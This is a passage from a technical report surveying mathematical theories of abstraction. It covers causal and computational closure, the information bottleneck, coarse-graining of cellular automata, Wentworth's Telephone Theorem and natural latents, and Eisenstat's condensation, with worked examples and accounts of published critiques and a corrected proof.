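Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that both imply computational closure if the high-level description depends only on the present low-level state. Computational closure does not imply the other two. Suppose states 1 and 3 each move to 1 or 2 with equal probability, while states 2 and 4 each move to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Merge 1 and 2 into A, and 3 and 4 into B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs is statistically identical to a series of fair coin flips. It has only one causal state, which is trivially a coarse-graining of any set of causal states, so the level is computationally closed. But it is not informationally closed. Odd-numbered states always lead to A and even-numbered states to B, so the full state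 provides one bit of information about the next letter that the earlier letters do not.

Lumpability explains the difference between informational and computational closure. For systems that meet some technical conditions, a level has informational closure when the merged causal states form a Markov chain from every starting distribution. Computational closure requires this for at least one starting distribution, so a disturbance can destroy it.

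The example from Rosas and colleagues that is closest to AI is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron is on or off. The designer stores patterns by using them to set the connections between neurons. The input to each neuron then depends only on how closely the network's current activity matches each stored pattern. If there are five patterns, five numbers, each measuring one match, are enough to predict how the matches will change, however many neurons there are. This high-level account of a neural network is exact, but they knew which five numbers to test because the patterns had been used to set the connections, whereas an engineer examining a trained network has no such list of patterns.

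Some of the other examples are also simpler than the systems they represent. Rosas and colleagues show that the total energy is causally closed in a model of magnetism, but they assume that swapping any two atomic magnets leaves the energy unchanged. This assumption excludes the usual model, in which each magnet interacts only with its neighbours. They also acknowledge that causal states are difficult to estimate from data in large systems.

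A level can be informationally closed without being interesting. A stream of pure noise is closed, for example, because nothing in the system helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues handle this by comparing the causal states of different levels, so that noise counts as trivial and two exact copies of a process count as one level. Their method maps all the closed levels and how they nest, but it does not select one to use. The review *Emergence* (2025) also finds it unclear how closure relates to novelty, which is one common definition of emergence.

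### Accepting some loss

The summaries so far have to preserve everything relevant to the target, but most probability distributions have no compact summary that does so exactly, as *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) notes. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a relaxed version in *The information bottleneck method*. Let X be the data, Y the variable that somebody wants to predict and T a summary computed from X, possibly with some randomness. The method looks for the T that minimises

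I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is how much information the summary keeps about the data, and I(T;Y) is the part of it that helps predict Y. The number β sets how much a useful bit counts relative to a stored bit. If β is small, the best summary stores nothing, and as β rises, the best summary stores more.

In the two-digit records from earlier in this report, X and Y share a first digit, S, and have unrelated second digits. Storing nothing scores 0, storing S scores 1 − β, and storing both digits of X scores 2 − β, where lower is better. The best choice is therefore to store nothing if β is below 1 and to store only S if β is above 1. Storing the second digit of X is never worthwhile, whatever the value of β, because that digit gives no information about Y.

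If the second digits instead match nine times out of ten, a full copy of this digit takes 1 bit to store and provides about 0.53 bits about Y. The best summary omits the digit when β is below about 1.56. Above that, it includes a deliberately noisy copy, which becomes more accurate as β rises. The method therefore gives a smooth range of summaries instead of one answer. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the resulting curve as the boundary between achievable and unachievable combinations of storage and usefulness.

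*Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) connected the information bottleneck method with computational mechanics. If X is a system's past, Y is its future, and the compressed variable T must keep all the information in X about Y, then the smallest possible T is the causal state. The choice of mutual information as the measure is less firmly grounded. According to *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), intuition seems to have motivated the choice, and a connection with a well-posed coding problem came only later.

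In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that deep networks follow the bottleneck principle when they learn. They estimated I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for each layer of small networks during training. Both rose at first, but then I(X;T) fell, as if the layers were discarding irrelevant detail about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the networks' success on new examples to this compression phase.

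Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed this. They traced the compression to the activation function in the original networks, which flattens out for large positive and negative inputs. Networks with the more common rectified linear units mostly showed no compression phase but still did well on new examples. If a network has no internal noise and gives different activations to different inputs, each layer keeps all the information in the input, and I(X;T) cannot fall. Experimenters see a fall only after rounding the activations into bins, so the result also depends on the size of the bins.

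*Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) cites Saxe's criticism as a reason not to use the bottleneck to explain deep learning, on the grounds that the original results were specific to their set-up. Engineers can still train a network to minimise the bottleneck objective directly, but we can't safely assume that a network trained without that objective contains the summary the bottleneck would choose.

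### Simplifying automata that have no shortcut

A *cellular automaton* is a row of cells that all update at once by the same rule. In the simplest family, each cell is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 such rules. Some produce plain stripes, others produce apparent randomness, and one, Rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can.

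Stephen Wolfram argued that many complex automata are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that finding their state after a million steps takes as much work as running all million steps. He suggested that irreducible systems are common in nature and that this is why complex systems are so hard to model. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether such automata might still have simple large-scale descriptions.

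They divided the row into blocks of N cells and chose a *projection*, which gives each possible block a single colour. Then they looked for a new rule that would operate on the coloured blocks. For every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then projecting had to give exactly the same result as projecting first and running the new rule for one step.

A projection is valid only if swapping one block for another of the same colour never changes the colour of any later block. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every two-colour projection for blocks of up to four cells, which meant testing 65,534 projections at the largest size. They also used a method that loses as little information as possible. It merges two kinds of block, then merges any others that must go together to restore consistency, until it reaches a valid projection or has merged everything.

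They found simpler versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-reversed forms. They suspected that larger blocks would work for these too, but lacked the computing power to check.

The cellular automaton rule 146, for example, produces a random-looking pattern. A cell turns black only if the three cells above it are all black or if the only black cell among them is an outer one. If the cells are grouped in threes, and a group is coloured black only when all three of its cells are black, the groups follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Large black regions therefore shrink steadily from their edges, and it is easy to predict when they will vanish. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested the effect of the discarded detail by replacing a short segment of the starting row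 with another that gave the same group colours. The difference spread through the cells without limit, but the group colours stayed exactly the same.

In rule 184, a simple model of traffic, black cells are cars that move right whenever the next cell is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs and counting the cars in each gives a three-colour automaton that distinguishes empty road, moving traffic and jams.

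The 240 successes vary greatly in value. For rule 110, blocks of six cells give a version with 63 colours instead of 64, which saves almost nothing. Rule 110 also has a much simpler version, but it contains almost no information. One pattern of five cells can appear only in the starting row, because no earlier row could produce it. If the projection colours this pattern black and everything else white, the coarse automaton turns white after one step and stays white. This correctly predicts something about an irreducible system, but Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledge that the prediction is trivial.

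Israeli and Goldenfeld's best example is a 14-colour automaton that can also perform any computation. With the cells grouped in pairs, it has a four-colour version in which no cell ever changes. This version correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them. The 14-colour automaton's designers had left part of its rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gap with an instruction to leave cells unchanged, which may have made the simplification easier. The example still proves that a system can be irreducible in detail and predictable in some visible respects, though these may not be the respects somebody needs.

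Simplification was far more common than chance would suggest. Israeli and Goldenfeld could simplify about one in 16 million random four-colour automata to two colours, but about a third of those they built by pairing the cells of the 256 simple rules. A rule for large blocks has an enormous table, but the table is full of regularities because all of it follows from the eight entries of the original rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjecture that almost every automaton has a simpler version at a large enough scale. Their evidence is numerical, and the simpler version may be the trivial kind that turns white at once.

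### Where the target comes from

In each of these theories, the user has to choose the target. Shalizi and Moore point out that an observer could put every possible state of a system into one macrostate and then predict, always correctly, that the system will stay in it. This grouping also satisfies lumpability and closure. People rule it out because they want to predict something in particular, which they specify by choosing the observables, the reward or Y. Israeli and Goldenfeld similarly conclude that an automaton rule often has several valid projections, and that the choice among them depends on what interests the observer.

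Taking the system's complete future as the target, to avoid choosing a narrower one, gives no reduction for the gas. Under reversible classical laws, two different arrangements of molecules never lead to the same future, so the smallest summary that predicts everything is the full list of positions and velocities.

One could instead score each level by how efficiently it predicts, using the ratio of predictive information to memory from Shalizi and Moore's proposed definition of emergence. The process that never repeats a 1 scores about 0.25/0.918, or 0.27. Any conserved quantity with more than one possible value scores 1, the maximum, because everything an observer remembers about it helps to predict it. That score suits the energy of the gas. But Rosas and colleagues describe an automaton, rule 150, that conserves whether the number of black cells is odd or even, at least when the row is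 joined into a ring. This parity also scores 1, although few people would think it the most useful fact about the pattern.

Using several targets gives some protection against a bad choice, though someone still has to choose them. A detail that is irrelevant to many tasks is safer to drop than one that is irrelevant to a single task. Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* gives a method for carrying state abstractions from one task to others.

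The obvious goal for a summary of a trained neural network's middle layer is to predict the network's output. The smallest summary that does this is the output itself, because the rest of the network computes the output from that layer. This summary merges all the activations that lead to the same answer, so it removes the intermediate concepts an engineer would be looking for.

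## Theory: information shared between distant parts of a system

Wentworth has tried to avoid choosing a target by asking which facts about one part of the world are available from many other places. A mouse running from a cat gains nothing by tracking each of the cat's hairs, because noise swamps their effects before they reach the mouse. But the mouse can detect the cat's position and direction, and so can a dog across the street and a person at a window. If only a few facts are available from far away, observers with very different aims will have mostly the same ones to work with.

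A related idea in physics is Wojciech Zurek's quantum Darwinism, an account of how quantum systems come to look classical. It emphasises facts that many separate parts of the environment record, partly because independent observers can then agree on them.

### A message passed along a chain

Wentworth's *Telephone Theorem* is named after the party game in which people whisper a message down a line. It concerns a chain of variables X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …, in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The chain can run through time or space. An example in space is a series of ever larger shells around a spinning gear. Anything an outside observer learns about the gear must come through every shell in between.

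The proof starts with what two links, Xₜ and a later one Xₜ₊ₖ, jointly reveal about X₀. There are two ways to split that information:

I(X₀; Xₜ, Xₜ₊ₖ) = I(X₀; Xₜ) + I(X₀; Xₜ₊ₖ | Xₜ)

I(X₀; Xₜ, Xₜ₊ₖ) = I(X₀; Xₜ₊ₖ) + I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₜ₊ₖ)

The last term of the upper line is zero, because the later link contains nothing about X₀ beyond what the earlier link contains. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(X₀; Xₜ) − I(X₀; Xₜ₊ₖ) = I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₜ₊ₖ).

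Mutual information cannot be negative, so information about X₀ never increases along the chain (the *data-processing inequality*). Since it also cannot fall below zero, it must level off. Far enough along the chain, both sides are therefore arbitrarily small for every k. The earlier link then adds almost nothing to what the later one reveals about X₀, so the two links support almost the same forecast, P(X₀|Xₜ) ≈ P(X₀|Xₜ₊ₖ). In the limit, this forecast carries all the information about X₀ that survives. Wentworth calls it a *deterministic constraint*, because an observer can compute the same value from either link.

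Suppose the message is two random bits, and each person in the chain repeats the first bit perfectly but gets the second wrong 10 per cent of the time. The first listener has about 1.53 bits of information about the original message, and the tenth has about 1.01. As the chain gets longer, this amount approaches 1 bit, because only the information about the first bit is preserved.

The constraint may hold only approximately at every finite distance. If a single bit is passed along a chain of people with error rates of 10 per cent, 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and so on, about half a bit of information survives however many people it passes through. Yet each link gives a slightly different forecast from the one before.

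### Conserved does not mean compact

The theorem shows that whatever information survives is constant in the limit, but it does not bound how much survives. A chain of perfect copyists also satisfies the theorem, and its "summary" is the whole message. The gas in its sealed box is such a chain through time, because its laws of motion are reversible.

Wentworth had claimed that, by the theorem, distant parts of a large system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary, meaning one made of few numbers, and he treated this as basically proven. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who had written out formal versions of his proofs, objected that the theorem does not establish how large the summary is. Wentworth agreed, replying that he had been a bit overexcited and that intuitions from physics had led him to assume that conserved quantities are few. He now thinks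 that assumption is arguably false in general. Our universe may still have small summaries, but the support for this comes from examples such as the gas rather than from the theorem.

The critics also doubted that the theory should focus on infinite distance. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy. Most concepts people use are similarly limited in range, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them are available at which distances. Wentworth agreed, and later added that the finite case had been harder than he expected.

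### When a small summary exists

Wentworth hoped that a result from statistics would help determine the form of these summaries. Statisticians call a summary of data *sufficient* for an unknown quantity if it keeps all the information the data contain about that quantity. For a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads in a thousand flips is sufficient, because the order of the flips adds no information about the bias.

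In the 1930s, Koopman, Pitman and Darmois showed that a sufficient summary of fixed size is unusual. Under some technical conditions, independent observations from one distribution allow it only if that distribution belongs to an *exponential family*, which means that the probability of an observation x has the form

P(x|θ) = h(x) · exp(U(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ),

where θ is the unknown quantity and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To combine many observations, one multiplies their probabilities and so adds up the values of g(x). The running total is the summary. In a gas, g is the energy of one molecule and θ is the temperature, so an observer who knows the total energy of a large sample can ignore the individual molecules when estimating the temperature.

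Wentworth's *generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem* drops the requirement that the observations be independent and identically distributed. Suppose each of a system's n variables interacts directly with only a few others, and a summary of D numbers is sufficient, with D far smaller than n. Then the system's distribution has the exponential form, except for factors that involve a relatively small number of variables, which means, roughly, that evidence from nearly all of the system can be added together.

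Nate Soares, who had earlier pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed this work and thought the theorem assumed what most needed explaining. It assumes that a small sufficient summary exists, and he wanted to know why such summaries exist so often in the world. A small unknown doesn't guarantee a small summary. For example, the centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a single number, but retaining all the evidence about it requires keeping every observation, though not their order. Wentworth called this "a great big gap" and said he had kept confusing the size of the unknown with the size of the summary.

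He had also hoped to prove that information shared across a system always leads to the exponential form. His proof was wrong, and he told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he thought the statement itself was 80 per cent likely to be false.

### Erasing and redrawing

Wentworth's next definition of an abstraction needed only a list of variables, whereas the Telephone Theorem requires someone to specify the chain. His procedure erases one variable at random, redraws it using the probabilities implied by all the others, and repeats this many times. The abstraction is the information about the original state that survives, which must have been present in more than one place. In a spinning gear, the rotation speed survives because the speed of an erased patch can be inferred from the rest of the gear. The thermal jitter of a single atom is lost once that atom is erased.

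Soares found that the theorem connecting this procedure to distant information held only for infinitely many variables, and that finite cases could behave differently from the limit. He wanted a theory that applied to windows, of which there are finitely many. Defining the concept of a window by the properties one could guess from other windows, such as width and tint, seems promising, but he worried that this is circular because an observer must already know which objects are windows. Chan, Lang and Jenner gave another problematic case, where every variable appears exactly twice. Everything then survives the procedure, so a useful definition must require information to be present in many places.

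Their most serious objection was that the answer depends on the choice of variables. For example, two particles might lie either both near +10 or both near −10 on a line. Either particle's position shows which side the pair is on, so the two positions share information. But a physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance doesn't show which side the pair is on, so these two variables don't share that information.

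Wentworth replied that physics determines the right variables, because influences are local and so the world divides into regions. He argued that redefining variables within a region is harmless and that only variables mixing distant regions cause problems. Some physicists who study quantum branching also use locality to choose variables. One of the critics was unconvinced, because physicists routinely use centres of mass, which can combine distant regions. Locality is also less useful inside a neural network, where any neuron in one layer may connect to any neuron in the next.

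They also objected that information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but nobody without the key can recover any of it. Two minds could likewise hold the same information in forms that neither could translate in practice. Wentworth fully accepted this criticism and said that representation had become his main topic.

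The critics also wanted experiments, since Wentworth regards the natural abstraction hypothesis as mostly an empirical claim. He had run a few but had not written them up. By his account, an attempt to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton, basically did not work, while one on an image-generating network went quite well. He defended the limited rigour by saying that he was trying to find the right answers quickly, and that people who formalise too early tend to formalise the wrong thing.

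### Mediation and redundancy

Natural latents are the successor to these ideas. They apply to finite systems, and the theorems about them come with errors measured in bits. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of a system, and Λ a latent variable. In the definitions of Wentworth and Lorell,

- *mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0;
- *redundancy* means that each part alone determines Λ, so H(Λ|X₁) = 0 and H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

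A natural latent satisfies both conditions, exactly or approximately. The two-digit records introduced earlier have an exact one, the coin S that determines their shared first digit. Given S, the records are independent, and either record alone reveals S. Bob's hidden two-digit number also mediates, but it fails redundancy because the second record does not reveal the number's second digit.

Temperature is the standard example of an approximate natural latent. Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium give almost the same estimate of its temperature, and given that temperature (for a fixed volume and number of molecules), the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about the other. Similarly, if one component of a Markov chain stays fixed for a long time while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled, the fixed component is an approximate natural latent between the early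 state and the late one.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let M be a mediator, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, and let R be a redundant variable, so that R can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Given M, the copy of R computed from X₁ is then independent of the copy computed from X₂. The two copies are always equal, so R is independent of itself given M. This is possible only if no uncertainty about R remains once M is known, so M determines R.

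The result survives small errors. Suppose M leaves ε₀ bits of dependence between the parts, X₁ leaves ε₁ bits of uncertainty about R, and X₂ leaves ε₂ bits. Then

H(R|M) ≤ I(R; X₁ | M) + ε₁

≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + I(X₁; R | X₂, M) + ε₁

≤ ε₀ + ε₂ + ε₁.

The first line holds because learning X₁ removes all but ε₁ bits of the uncertainty about R. The middle line holds because R and X₂ together reveal at least as much about X₁ as R does alone. The last line holds because knowing X₂ leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about R, so then learning R can add at most ε₂ bits of information about X₁. Wentworth and Lorell's proof manipulates diagrams of Bayes nets, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* restates the theorem and its proof in terms of entropies.

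A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable, so every other mediator determines it, and it determines every other redundant variable. It is therefore the smallest variable that accounts for the dependence between the parts, and the largest that can be determined from either part alone. If a system has two natural latents, each determines the other, so they can differ only in how their values are labelled, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

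### Translating between two agents

The uniqueness result leads to a theorem about translation. Suppose Alice and Bob each build a model of the same environment. The theorem assumes that

1. they assign the same probability to every possible pair of values of X₁ and X₂;
2. they divide what they observe into the same two parts;
3. each agent's latent mediates between those parts in that agent's own model.

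Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he chose, exactly when hers is a natural latent. The theorem just proved gives one direction, since Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. For the other direction, Bob could choose X₁ as his latent, because X₁ is fully known given itself and the parts are therefore trivially independent given X₁. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too, and it therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

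Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to help their concepts survive future changes of theory. If a later theory makes the same predictions about two parts of the world and accounts for all the dependence between them, it will contain any natural latent that the old theory identified.

But containing a concept is a weak requirement. If Bob memorises X₁, he satisfies every assumption and Alice's latent is a function of his memory, but no part of his model has to correspond specifically to her concept. If a network meets the assumptions, the theorem guarantees that the information is present, but it doesn't show an engineer where the information is or guarantee that anyone can feasibly extract it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents must still work out which of each other's words refer to which latents.

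### Two bits and two thousand flips

Exact natural latents are fragile. Let X₁ and X₂ be two fair bits that agree 90 per cent of the time. A redundant variable must have the same value whether computed from X₁ or from X₂. Because all four combinations of the bits can occur, only a constant meets this condition, and a constant leaves all 0.531 bits of shared information unmediated. If X₁ is the latent instead, it mediates perfectly but is not redundant, because X₂ leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about it.

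An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts are independent given some quantity that can be computed from either part alone. Consider a table of joint probabilities with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. It must be possible to reorder the rows and columns so that the non-zero entries fall into blocks that share no rows or columns, with the two parts independent inside each block. The natural latent is the label of the block. The two bits have no exact natural latent, because all four cells of their table are non-zero and so form a single block, and the bits are not independent inside it.

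Wentworth and Lorell use a larger example to show how the errors behave. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, the more common side, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half. The probability of this is about 0.06, and in that range the median is uncertain by up to one bit.

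If we allow 0.058 bits of error for each redundancy condition, the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so ε₁ is zero and the bound halves to about 0.06 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, though, because it accounts for less than one of the roughly 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. They share this much because each gives a fairly precise estimate of the bias. The table compares the examples, with all errors in bits.

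| Observed parts | Latent | Dependence left between the parts | Uncertainty given the first part | Uncertainty given the second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit records | Shared coin S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-digit records | Bob's two-digit number | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bits that agree 90% of the time | A constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Bits that agree 90% of the time | The first bit | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Two batches of 1,000 flips | Median of the first batch | 2.94 | 0 | 0.058 |

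### How often the conditions hold

Many systems have no good natural latent. In an earlier post, Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two flips of a coin with unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but one flip is too little data to estimate it. If every bias is equally likely, the flips agree two thirds of the time and share only 0.08 bits of information. A constant used as the latent would therefore have an error of only 0.08 bits while explaining none of the dependence. An error in bits means little unless it is compared with the amount of information the parts share.

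Even plenty of data does not fully solve the problem for a continuous quantity. When Carol adds a second batch of flips as large as her first, her uncertainty about the bias shrinks by a factor of about √2, or half a bit, whether each batch has a thousand flips or a billion. Each batch alone therefore lacks about half a bit of information about the bias that the other would supply. The information the batches share grows with their size, so the missing half bit becomes a smaller fraction of it.

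The proven error bound grows with the number of parts, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two sets of 500. Grouping doesn't help when different parts share different things. Suppose three people hold two random bits each, and each pair of people has one bit in common. No bit is common to all three, so the only redundant variable is a constant, which explains none of the dependence between what they hold. *Condensation*, the theory in the next section, allows separate latents for information that only some of the parts share.

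Redundancy may also be the wrong criterion for some concepts. One reader asked how it accounts for the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on a bedroom floor make three objects, but looking at only one of them does not show how many there are.

The assumption that Alice and Bob make identical predictions is strong, and near agreement is not a safe substitute. Suppose Alice believes that two records, each a million random bits long, are unrelated. Bob agrees, except that he allows a one in a thousand chance that the second record is a copy of the first. If Alice is right, Bob's log loss is less than 0.002 bits higher than hers. Alice's natural latent is a constant. Bob's is the entire million-bit string if there was a copy, and "no copy" otherwise. His latent satisfies mediation exactly and redundancy to within about 0.011 bits, yet under his own probabilities it contains on average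 about 1,000 bits that Alice's lacks. People and networks never agree perfectly about anything complicated, so applying the theorem to them requires a further assumption about how their predictions differ.

### The missing link between two definitions

Wentworth and Lorell have used two versions of redundancy. The version above, which they call *deterministic*, requires each part to determine the latent's value. The *stochastic* version requires only that, given one part, the other adds no information about the latent, so some uncertainty about the latent may remain.

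For example, the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. If both change at nearly the same temperature, an observer who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, so the temperature can be a stochastic natural latent. It isn't a deterministic one, because a foggy mirror leaves the exact temperature unknown. The deterministic latent is whether the bathroom is warm enough to fog the mirror.

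The stochastic version suits quantities such as the bias of a die, which no finite number of rolls can determine exactly. The remaining uncertainty can even be necessary. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if the latent were the exact average of all the rolls, anyone who knew it and every roll but one could work out the last roll. The rolls would then be dependent given the latent, which was meant to make them independent. A slightly noisy estimate of the bias avoids this.

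Stochastic latents are also easier to test for in a dataset, where one can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. However, they guarantee less about translation. Alice could add a private coin flip to her latent without violating the stochastic conditions, and Bob could not recover it. *Minimal motivation of natural latents* gives the general result that Bob's latent determines the probabilities of Alice's, but not necessarily its value. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced the stricter version, which avoids this problem and is unique up to relabelling.

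Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to prove that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. The exact case is easy because the block label in the probability table is always available as the deterministic latent. The approximate case was so difficult that in April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof.

They published their own that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It first *resampled* the latent, replacing its value with a fresh one drawn using only one of the two parts. This satisfies one of the redundancy conditions exactly, and an earlier result of theirs seemed to show that it does little damage to the other. They then took a latent for which no error could fall without another rising, and showed that merging some of its values would make it deterministic. The paper on translation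 followed in September and adopted the deterministic definition in the belief that this lost no generality.

The proof was wrong. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty, but the proof appeared just before they started, so they set out to improve its error bound instead. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, and they spent several more days confirming it (Harwood and Gillen, 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*). The faulty step was the result about resampling, which measures errors using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the usual measure in this work of how far one distribution is from another.

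At the end of October, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the step that measures error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds one bit, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence can be infinite, so a small Jensen–Shannon error does not guarantee a small Kullback–Leibler error. Harwood and Gillen later proved some partial results. In one of the simplest, Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, shows that if a latent is a function of X₁ and X₂ together, its redundancy errors are at most H(X₂|X₁) and H(X₁|X₂). These bounds are useful only when each part almost determines the other.

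Wentworth and Lorell announced a new proof in August 2026, a year after the original attempt. A note on their web version of the translation paper still describes the problem as open, probably because the note predates the announcement. The previous proof stood for about two months until two outsiders worked through every step, so the new one is best treated as provisional until someone has checked it as thoroughly.

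The translation theorem does not depend on whether the new proof is right, since its own proof uses the deterministic definition from the start, but how widely the theorem applies does. If the new proof is right, a researcher who finds an approximate stochastic latent in a dataset will know that a deterministic one with a comparable error also exists. Otherwise, she will have to find the deterministic latent directly before using the theorem.

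## Theory: dividing a summary into separate concepts

A natural latent is a single variable, whereas a person has thousands of concepts and uses only a few at a time. Compression can fail to find these concepts. A short code has to exploit regularities in the data, but even the shortest possible code can contain nothing that anyone would call a concept.

Suppose a referee records in binary the moves of a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random. If the referee encodes each round separately, the best code uses one digit for one move and two for each of the others, an average of about 1.67 digits per round. Five rounds have 3^5 = 243 possible outcomes, which fit within the 256 settings of eight digits, so encoding five rounds together takes only 1.6 digits per round. But the eight digits do not correspond to particular rounds, so a reader who wants only the third move generally has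 to decode all of them.

Code length gives no reason to avoid mixing, even when mixing doesn't shorten the code. Let S, A, B and C be four fair coin flips. One file stores the flips themselves. A scrambled file stores four digits, each recording whether the number of heads among a different three of the flips is odd. Both files hold 4 bits and allow a reader to recover every flip, but recovering C alone takes three digits from the scrambled file and only one from the first.

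In his 2025 paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts*, Sam Eisenstat judges a store of information by how much of it people must read to answer particular questions. In a 2026 talk on this work, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, he says his wider aim is to understand which features of the world, and of our representations of it, let people learn words from each other and let different neural networks learn corresponding representations.

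### Notebooks tagged with questions

Abram Demski, who reviewed the theory in *Condensation* (2025), pictures an information desk where clerks answer questions from notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A guest asks one or more questions together, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, and shelf space and the clerk's thinking don't count. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so that subject is best kept in its own notebook, tagged for questions about either field. Otherwise, the clerk would fetch the same material twice for a guest who asked about both.

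In the mathematical version, the answers are the *given variables* and the notebooks are latent variables. The tags form the *contribution relation* between latents and the given variables they contribute to. Each given variable must be computable from the latents that contribute to it. The *scope* of a latent is the set of given variables it contributes to, and latents with the same scope count as a single latent.

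The *simple score* of a query is the total entropy of all the latents that contribute to at least one of the query's given variables. It can't be lower than the joint entropy of those variables, because the latents determine them.

For example, suppose three questions have the answers Y₁ = (S, A), Y₂ = (S, B) and Y₃ = C, where S, A, B and C are the four coin flips. Y₁ and Y₂ are the two-digit records from earlier. In a divided store, the latent S contributes to both Y₁ and Y₂, while A, B and C each contribute to one given variable. The table compares this store with two alternatives, with all values in bits.

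| Query | Joint entropy | One undivided store | A separate store for each answer | Divided store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y₁ | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Y₃ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Y₁ and Y₂ | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The divided store also meets the bound on the three queries that the table omits. Separate stores do equally well, except that answering a query for Y₁ and Y₂ together requires reading S twice.

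The simple score is too high when one latent helps to encode another. Suppose A can be 1 only if S is 1, and is then decided by a fair coin flip. A has an entropy of 0.81 bits, but an average of only 0.5 bits once S is known. Any query that retrieves A also retrieves S, so the notebook for A can be shorter. Eisenstat's *conditioned score* therefore counts the entropy of each latent given all the latents whose scopes strictly contain its own. For Y₁ this is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits, which equals the entropy of Y₁.

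The conditioned score obeys the same lower bound. If the retrieved latents are listed with larger scopes first, their joint entropy is the sum of each latent's entropy given the latents before it. The conditioned score uses less information to predict each latent, so it can't be smaller than this sum.

Eisenstat calls a set of latents a *perfect condensation* if the conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every query. The set is *simply perfect* if the simple score does too.

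### When perfect condensation is possible

Eisenstat proved that a valid set of latents is a perfect condensation exactly when two conditions hold:

- Each latent can be computed from any one of the given variables it contributes to.
- The latents fit a Bayes net in which the parents of each latent are the latents whose scopes strictly contain its own.

Many distributions have no such latents. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be fair coin flips, and let Y₃ record whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, so only a constant can be computed from either one alone and have the same value both ways. The first condition therefore allows only a separate latent for each answer. Those latents require 3 bits when someone asks for all three answers, although the joint entropy is 2 bits. Making Y₃ depend on the stored values of Y₁ and Y₂ removes the extra bit but increases the number of bits needed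 for Y₃ alone from 1 to 2. Demski says such failures occur because interaction information, a measure of what three or more variables have in common, can be negative.

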